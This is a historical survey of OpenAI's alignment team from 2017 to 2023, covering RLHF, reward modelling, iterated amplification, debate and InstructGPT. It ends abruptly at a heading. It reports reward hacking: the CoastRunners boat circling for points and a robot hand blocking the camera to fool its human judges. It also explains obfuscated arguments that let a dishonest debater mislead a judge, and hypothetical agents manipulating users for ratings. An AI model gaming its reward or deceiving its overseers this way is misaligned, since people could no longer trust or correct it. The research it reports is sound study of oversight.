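# OpenAI's original alignment team, 2017–2023: human feedback, InstructGPT and scalable oversight

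## 2016–2018: learning goals from human comparisons, and proposals for supervising harder work

OpenAI's original alignment team was a small research group that worked from 2017 to mid-2023 on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its users or developers intend. Paul Christiano led it until 2021, and Jan Leike after that. Its best-known contribution is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior instead of on a score a programmer wrote. The group first tried RLHF on video games and simulated robots. Later it used the method to turn GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. It also worked on a harder problem, now usually called scalable oversight, of how people can supervise AI work that they could not judge reliably unaided.

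### The group and its collaborators

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its safety research took shape around Dario Amodei, who arrived from Google Brain in 2016. OpenAI introduced him as a main co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on accidents in machine learning. Christiano, another co-author, was then a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley. Brockman wrote in *Team update* that Christiano had "written extensively" about AI safety. Christiano joined OpenAI as an intern and was working full-time by the *Team update* that gave the total staff as 45 people.

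In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to oversee safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research the grant funded. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

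The OpenAI Foundation, which appointed Christiano to its board in September 2026, says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. The "alignment" label is partly retrospective. The group was still called OpenAI's safety team in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), and Daniel Filan, introducing Christiano in a later interview, described him as "eventually" running a language model alignment team. Christiano used "alignment" in a fairly modest sense, calling a system aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do, even if it is incompetent.

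Before joining OpenAI, Leike worked on safety at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The first big result came from a collaboration between the two companies. In *Learning through human feedback* (2017), Leike, Martic and Legg credit the work to themselves at DeepMind and to Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown at OpenAI.

### Why hand-written rewards fail

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent (the system being trained) learns by trial and error to get a high score, called the reward. Normally a programmer writes the rule that determines the reward. This is easy for a board game, because the goal is to win and the game's rules define winning. For most other things people want, a programmer can easily write a rule that is only nearly right.

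In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Amodei gave an example of what can happen when a reward is only nearly right. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect that aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It scored 20 percent more on average than human players, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course.

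DeepMind (2020) attributed the failure to reward shaping, which means giving intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they have a special mathematical form (roughly, one in which going round in a circle earns nothing). Driving in circles was therefore the best strategy for the problem the agent had been set.

Clark and Amodei listed some possible remedies, including imitating human players and carrying over a "common sense" reward from similar games. Human feedback was the one that mattered for later work. They thought a very small amount of it might have stopped the boat from circling.

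### Learning the reward from comparisons

The obvious way to use human feedback is to have a person hand out the reward. But an RL agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can sit and grade all of it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge a tiny sample of the behavior instead, and trained a second neural network to predict those judgments. This network is the reward model, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. Three processes run at the same time:

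1. The agent acts in its environment, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The software takes pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or reports that the two can't be compared.
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

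People compared clips because they found it much easier to be consistent about which of two clips is better than about how many points a clip deserves. A formula then links comparisons to rewards. The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. Call the sums for the two clips R₁ and R₂. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the sums are 3 and 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1, exp(2) is about 7.4, and P is 20.1 / 27.5, or 73%. Only the difference between the sums matters, so 103 and 102 would also give 73%. This is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics. Chess ratings convert a gap in rating points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

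Training the reward model requires a measure of how wrong it is, called the loss. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person in the example picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person picks clip 2, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the correction to the model is larger. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip. Since people sometimes press the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and keeps a single slip from distorting the model too much. They trained several reward models, normally three, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most, but choosing pairs this way hurt performance on some tasks.

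The loop between labeling and RL matters more than any of these details. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no earlier clip covered, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In the video game Pong, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless identical rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training largely fixed these problems.

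#### What it achieved

The first tests used tasks that already had a score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained by RL on the real score. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that always preferred the higher-scoring clip, the agent did slightly better than with the real score, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that usually leads to success.

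Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game had mixed results across seven Atari games. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent beat the standard RL algorithm it was compared with, because labelers rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the standard algorithm had to make a successful pass by chance. In Qbert, the agent trained with human labels never got beyond the first level. Leike and colleagues listed both Qbert and Breakout as games where the method did not work at all. The human-feedback results come from a single training run per task, so small differences between games don't mean much.

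The more telling tests had no score to hide. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. OpenAI reported that the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. For comparison the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and got a flip that worked but was a good deal less elegant. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. (Here the researchers did the judging themselves. Contractors had supplied most of the labels for the benchmark tasks.)

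Christiano and colleagues cite much earlier work on learning from human preferences. Their contribution was to scale it up. People judged less than 1% of the agent's behavior, and an Atari run cost about $36 in labeling, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing. Labels were already cheap enough that reducing their cost further would make little difference.

At the time, the method had been shown to work only on toy problems, as Amodei conceded in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). He also said it might one day help with tasks whose goals are hard to put into numbers, such as writing and tech support. Christiano later told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that RLHF was very simple and that people would probably have done it anyway, so his work on it was "mostly a case of acceleration".

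#### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Another failure in the 2017 work, unlike the Pong rallies, came from the judges' own mistakes. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts on video. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons would not have helped, because the judges sincerely mistook this for a grasp. OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

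Adding the white lines worked because someone could see what was wrong. When people can't tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one, they can't make that kind of fix, and RLHF will train the system to give plausible answers whether or not they are sound.

### Iterated amplification

In 2018 the OpenAI group published two proposals for supervising work that people cannot judge. (DeepMind contributed a relative of both, recursive reward modeling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which became important to the team after Leike's move to OpenAI.)

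*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A person can neither demonstrate the right behavior for these tasks nor recognize it, and the outcomes take years to observe. Training instead on a short-term measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, might teach a capable agent to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, a higher-stakes version of the CoastRunners problem.

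The researchers proposed building the training signal out of smaller judgments. To decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, for example, a person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost, which districts it would serve badly, and how often it would break down. Copies of the current AI model answer these subquestions, and the person weighs the answers to reach a decision. The person and the copies together should do at least slightly better than one copy alone, so the researchers train the model to give their combined answer in one step. Copies of the improved model then help the person produce better answers in the next round, and the cycle repeats.

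At first the model answers at random and gives the person no useful help. It learns to answer questions the person can answer alone, then questions one step harder, and so on. To save human time, a second model learns to imitate the person's part (choosing subquestions and combining the answers) and produces most of the training data. If everything goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would conclude. The procedure resembles the way AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned Go from its own search. Unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won, the procedure has no outside standard, and the goal is defined entirely by how the person splits questions and combines answers.

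The experiments covered five algorithmic puzzles rather than tasks like transit planning. In one, the model had to work out where a given item ends up when a fixed shuffle of 64 items is repeated k times, for k up to 63. This can be broken down by finding where the item is after half the shuffles, then finding where it goes from there in the remaining half. Questions about two or three shuffles can be answered this way without the model's help. Once the model has learned those answers, they can be used to answer questions about four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen. The other puzzles involved evaluating chains of variable assignments, adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, measuring distances in a network, and finding which tree of a forest a point belongs to.

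On all five tasks, amplification learned almost as fast as supervised learning from correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

In these experiments, a hand-coded program rather than a person did the splitting, on puzzles with a known way to split them. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks. They did show that training can be stable even though the model's target changes as it learns, which was not obvious beforehand. The key assumption, that a person coordinating several copies of the model outperforms a single copy, rested on an analogy with human organizations.

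Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that had worked on AI risk for years, argued in 2018 that the scheme fails at this point. Good people can each operate one part of a large machine without any of them understanding what the whole machine is doing, and then their goodness has no influence on the result. If a group of limited workers became much smarter than its members, Yudkowsky expected it to be running some process that none of them could vouch for. He added that imitating people faithfully enough to preserve their good intentions would already take a dangerously powerful AI. Christiano replied that he was not relying on aligned parts to make an aligned whole. He thought misalignment came from particular optimization pressures, so he planned to start with weak agents free of harmful pressures, combine them in ways that add ability without adding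 such pressures, and repeat. He agreed that perfect imitation was out of reach, so he also needed a way for a stronger overseer to see why a weaker agent acts as it does and a way to prevent rare disastrous failures. He said that a proof that either was impossible would largely persuade him that his approach was doomed. Christiano traced the disagreement about combining agents to whether difficult thinking can be divided into pieces, which he hoped to settle by experiment. Yudkowsky named as his crux whether imperfect copies of people keep their goodness, and how anyone could get faithful copies out of powerful AIs that cannot be trusted. Language models have since made close imitation of human writing look far less demanding than Yudkowsky supposed, but this does not resolve his objection about the combined system.

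### Debate

In amplification, a person has to organize the work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), published a few months earlier, proposed a method in which the person only has to judge an argument. Two AI agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and that agent wins the zero-sum game. The agents train by playing this game against each other, much as AlphaZero trained at Go. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate, because an agent that expects a capable opponent has reason to open with something it can defend.

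Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate over where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each side attacks what it thinks is the weakest point, so the argument follows one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the judge doesn't have to survey every consideration about every destination. This depends on the paper's explicit claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

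#### The analogy with complexity theory

To estimate which problems a weak judge might handle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows only moderately with the size of the question. Such a judge can solve problems in the class P on its own, and problems in NP if it only has to check someone else's solution, which corresponds to ordinary RL from human feedback. Letting an opponent reply extends the judge's reach to a class one level higher, and each further exchange adds another level. If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially, however long the computation takes.

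For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range too large for anyone to check number by number. She must also split that total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. After about a hundred rounds a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime, so Alice loses if her original total was false.

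Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy. It rests on strong assumptions, namely perfect play and a judge who never gets the last small step wrong. It also requires a lot of the honest debater, since Alice has to know the right count before she can defend it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this weakness. In the original scheme, an honest debater might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In the revised protocols, a polynomial number is enough, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more computation. The protocols also cover systems that behave partly at random. Theoretical work on debate has continued, for example in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026).

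#### The experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough for judging to be useful, so the debate paper's only machine experiment used images. Two agents saw an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but the judge, a small neural network, did not. One agent argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in all. They could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them. The judge then decided from those pixels alone. Because the debaters saw the whole image, they knew more than the judge, and this stood in for being better at reasoning.

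| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar may change the claim | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last two columns give the share of games that the honest agent won. Making the liar commit to a digit at the start accounted for about two thirds of the gain with four pixels and about half with six. Successful lies were concentrated in a few pairs of digits, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to their rules, which let debaters reveal only inked pixels, so the honest agent could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

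The result is clear, but the setting was very favorable. The debaters were untrained search programs that tried thousands of continuations per move with full access to the judge. The researchers also assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie, so the experiment shows that honesty wins under good play, but not whether agents would discover this in training. Every statement in the game revealed a true pixel, unlike sentences, which can be false, vague or merely persuasive.

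The human judge was the larger unknown. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues worried that if a debater opened with a popular falsehood, the opponent might be unable to change the judge's mind. They thought that panels of judges, or training in judging, might help. The complexity argument implies that debate works well above some level of judging skill, but it does not establish whether people are above that level. The group had built a website where two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. In informal games, the honest player usually won. The researchers remarked that one could believe debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for difficult moral questions. Formal trials with human debaters came in the team's next period.

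## 2019–2021: human feedback reaches language models, debate is tested on people, and the team divides

The group next applied RLHF to language models, which amplification and debate would also need. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) listed four safety teams: Reflection, Clarity, Foresight and Robustness. Christiano led the Reflection team, which worked on both human feedback and debate.

### Human feedback for GPT-2

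In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and trained it on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one cheerfully and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

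A labeler saw four outputs for each text and picked the best. Most of the effort goes into reading the text, so choosing among four outputs yields more information for the same work than choosing between two. The reward model learned from these choices much as in the Atari experiments, except that it assigned probabilities to four options instead of two. The models that Ziegler and colleagues highlighted were trained on 5,000 choices for each style task and 60,000 for each summarization task.

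#### The KL penalty

A language model trained only to please a reward model can find text that scores well and means nothing. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for positive sentiment, as measured by a program, with nothing to hold it back. It produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". To prevent this they used a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ), following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. The reward becomes

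R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for an output, π is the probability that the tuned model gives to that output, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If r is 2, β is 0.1 and the tuned model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write the text, then R = 2 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 1.31.

The penalty keeps the model's outputs varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably. In the style tasks, it also helped define the goal, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

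It still leaves the model a lot of room to change. The best possible model under this formula multiplies the original model's probability for each output by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds against another output by about 22,000.

On the style tasks, labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. They also preferred it 77% of the time to a model trained on the automatic sentiment measure, which came from Amazon reviews. Using 20,000 comparisons instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

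#### Summaries that were mostly copied

On summarization, labelers preferred the model trained with 60,000 comparisons so often that the results looked almost too good to be true. The table gives the share of texts on which they preferred it.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
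| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row explains the others, because it shows that the model had learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. It was somewhat selective, reusing the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". But untuned GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so the reward model may have learned little more than to favor copying.

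The labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy but were not told to penalize copying. Copied sentences are usually true to their source, and copying is quick to check. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model, which paraphrased badly and mixed up names. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own". Researchers and labelers picked the same best option roughly 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for two researchers and 25% expected by chance.

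Ziegler and colleagues blamed poor labels, and in particular their practice of collecting them continuously during training. By the time they spotted a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They planned to collect labels in batches instead. This failure differed from that of the 2017 robot hand, which had misled its judges, because a conscientious labeler could follow the summarization instructions exactly and still reward something the researchers did not want.

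#### The reversed sign

A programming error caused the other well-known failure. A bug introduced while reorganizing the code reversed the sign of the reward, so training now favored the outputs that labelers would rate worst. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler halt training, just as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production.

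### Better summaries through closer work with labelers

The team returned to summarization a year later. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used larger, GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They also changed how they worked with labelers, giving them detailed instructions, answering questions in a shared chat room and sending regular feedback. They alternated between collecting large batches of comparisons and retraining, as the GPT-2 project had recommended. Labelers now chose between two summaries and agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

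The data came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words) long, to limit the effect of length on people's judgments. Copying the opening sentences works poorly on these posts, which made the dataset a better test than news articles. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model to imitate the Reddit summaries. They then trained a reward model on labelers' comparisons and used RL with a KL penalty that kept the model close to its supervised version. They published nearly 65,000 of the comparisons.

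Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter model was about 70%, partly because its summaries were longer, and fell to about 65% after correcting for length. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave this model's summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written summaries and 20% for those from a supervised model of the same size.

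These figures don't cleanly separate the effect of human feedback from the effect of better data. The supervised models imitated what Reddit users had written, while the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of careful labeling. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not pay for an equivalent amount of high-quality written examples, which would have been a fairer comparison. RL on the larger model also took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one specialized processor for 320 days.

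The models also did well on news articles, which they had not been fine-tuned on. The larger model's summaries scored almost as well as those of a same-sized model fine-tuned on human-written news summaries, despite being about half as long. This is good evidence that the models had learned something general about summarizing, but the human-written summaries were a weak standard of comparison. Labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked by hand. The labelers of 2019 may therefore have been less wrong about copied news summaries than the researchers had thought.

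The larger reward model scored a correct summary above a version with the people's roles swapped 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. The summaries also got worse when the researchers optimized too hard against a reward model, a problem known as overoptimization.

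ROUGE, an older automatic measure of summary quality that counts words shared with a human-written summary, was less reliable. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from supervised models, and no more often than chance on summaries from the models trained with human feedback.

A reader can check a summary of a Reddit post against the original in a minute. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tasks whose output people can't easily evaluate, and another part of the Reflection team was already experimenting with such tasks.

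### Debates between people

Language models were still too weak to debate, so the team had people play the part of the AI systems. Irving and Amanda Askell had argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that alignment depends on facts about human reasoning and bias that only experiments with people can establish. Beth Barnes led the trials. She had earlier been a research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, according to the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021).

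Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, described the trials they ran in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who did not. One defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer. Most of the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding more than calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

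At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and the team planned to have online workers judge the transcripts. Those workers tended to rush, but the debates did not work reliably even with very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a problem. Barnes and colleagues then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They ran debates among themselves, looked for the trick that had helped the dishonest side, and changed the rules to block it.

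In early debates, a dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or steer the discussion back to the most persuasive part of their case. Under the new rules, each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims and could object to the other's claims. The next round dealt with a single disputed objection. The debate narrowed until the judge had only a small, specific point to decide, and the judge's decision on that point settled the whole debate.

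The narrower format exposed another weakness. Debaters had 250 characters to explain concepts that were new to the judge, and a dishonest debater could make a vague claim and decide later what it meant. Barnes and colleagues responded with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't tailor its answer to what happened later. Saving a copy of an AI system is easy. In debates between people, a teammate who had read only the earlier part could stand in. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long proofs.

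The scoring also had to discourage exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the other says 99.99%. The exaggerator will look more accurate 98 times in 100, so a rule that simply rewards the winner would teach debaters to exaggerate. The remedy was to score each probability by its logarithm. The exaggerator then scores about 0.02 more than the honest debater when the claim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, which is a lower score on average.

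#### Obfuscated arguments

None of these rules stopped a trick that Barnes and Christiano called the obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. The dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can locate.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factors apart from itself, picks a suitable number X, and makes two claims, that no such factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one of the two claims is false, but neither debater knows enough about the factors to say which.

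Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can then defend each of the two in the same way, giving four claims, of which one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and still only one is false, so a judge who checks a claim at random will almost certainly find it correct.

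A dishonest debater can claim that a long, sound argument must contain an error somewhere, so the judge can't rely on that objection when an honest debater makes it about a flawed argument. The two cases are hard to tell apart because any step the judge checks will be right in the sound argument and almost always right in the flawed one. Rules that favor the side making the argument let obfuscated arguments win, while rules that favor the doubter cause true but complicated claims to lose.

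Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA example would cause trouble, because the honest debater could probably explain to the judge why proving a number composite is much easier than factoring it. They worried more about the physics problems. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. An expert might sense that an argument was taking an odd route, but that sense comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify step by step to a layperson. The evidence is limited because the same small group devised the arguments and looked for the flaws, and had not systematically tried the arguments on outside experts.

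If the problem is general, debate loses much of its appeal. The complexity results had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few. In complexity theory terms, this reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems for which someone can write out a complete proof of manageable length and a judge can check it. Barnes and Christiano thought the same difficulty might limit iterated amplification.

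*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial answer. In its protocol, one AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each part, so it does not have to identify the false one. An honest estimator can then win on average against a dishonest prover while using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a "stable" argument, whose conclusion remains likely even when the estimator is unsure of each part. Some problems may have no stable argument that a prover can find efficiently. Training is another obstacle. When Guan and Hou trained agents to play this game in *When Debate Fails* (2026), the agents settled on exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or on uninformative play. The problem is much better defined than it was in 2020, but nobody has solved it in general.

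### The departures

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues. OpenAI said their new project, which became Anthropic, would probably focus less on product development and more on research. *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, an online discussion from the time, lists others who left over the next few months, including Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Amanda Askell.

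The founders have cited concerns about safety. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by building and selling products, with "public-good" companies, which would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He put OpenAI in the market group and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. A 2026 Wall Street Journal article, carried by To Vima, revealed the memo and described years of quarrels over power and credit. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Amodei to stay, he insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The article relies on interviews with people close to both sides, so its account of who wronged whom deserves some caution, but safety was evidently not the only reason for the split.

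Christiano left separately in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. In *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session that spring, he said he had left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems, and OpenAI was not the best place to do that. He had generally expected to return to such work at some point. He thought there was about a 50% chance of finding an alignment algorithm that looks on paper as if it should just work, and that most people around him were less hopeful. He planned to start small, perhaps hiring two researchers in 2021.

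He did not advise others against working at AI companies. Answering the question *Do you still think that people interested in alignment research should apply*, he said alignment might fail simply because people did a poor job under pressure, and that strong teams working on the most advanced models were the best protection against this. He thought such teams would still be important for testing and adopting big new ideas if alignment turned out to need them.

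To some outsiders, OpenAI seemed to have lost its alignment effort. One participant in the online discussion wondered "what AI Alignment research is left at OpenAI". The claim that most of the alignment staff had gone to Anthropic later became common. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, denied it in 2022, though he said that most of the company's interpretability work, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had stopped.

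The record of the summarization project supports Hilton on the first point. Of the seven Reflection team members it credits, only Christiano, who went to ARC, is among the people named in the discussion as leaving around the same time as Amodei. That list of departures is incomplete, and the size of the loss also depends on who counts as alignment staff. It looks much larger if the definition includes Olah, who led interpretability research, and Amodei, who had overseen safety work since 2016. But most of the people who had made human feedback work on language models were still at OpenAI.

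Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021 after four years at DeepMind, according to AXRP's *24* (2023), and took over the alignment team.

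## 2021–2023: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the dispute over RLHF

By 2021 the summarization work had made human feedback look ready for use in a product. Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it to GPT-3, which OpenAI had been selling since 2020 through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model. GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gave the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old. GPT-3 might respond by explaining gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would come next on a random web page.

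### Training InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in three stages:

1. Labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the requests given to a model), and supervised fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. A reward model learned to predict these rankings.
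3. RL trained the model from the first stage to score well with the reward model. This used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

A labeler who ranks nine outputs for a prompt produces 36 pairwise comparisons after reading the prompt only once. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the language model it was used to train had 175 billion, because training a reward model of that size could be unstable.

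Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's test page, the Playground, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers had to write the prompts for the first version of InstructGPT themselves.

The third stage used the same reward with a KL penalty as the summarization project, and added one more term. For the best-known version, RL maximized the average of

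r − β × ln(π / ρ) + γ × ln π(pretraining text)

where ρ now comes from the first-stage model. The last term is the logarithm of the probability that the tuned model gives to passages from GPT-3's original training data, and γ sets its weight. Without it, the tuned models got worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would not adopt a technique that made their models less capable. The extra term reduced the loss on every affected test and lifted one score, on the common-sense test HellaSwag, above GPT-3's. Two reading tests and translation still lagged. Strengthening the KL penalty instead cost a good deal of reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

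All this took little computing power. The RL run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second), compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) therefore described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

### What improved and what did not

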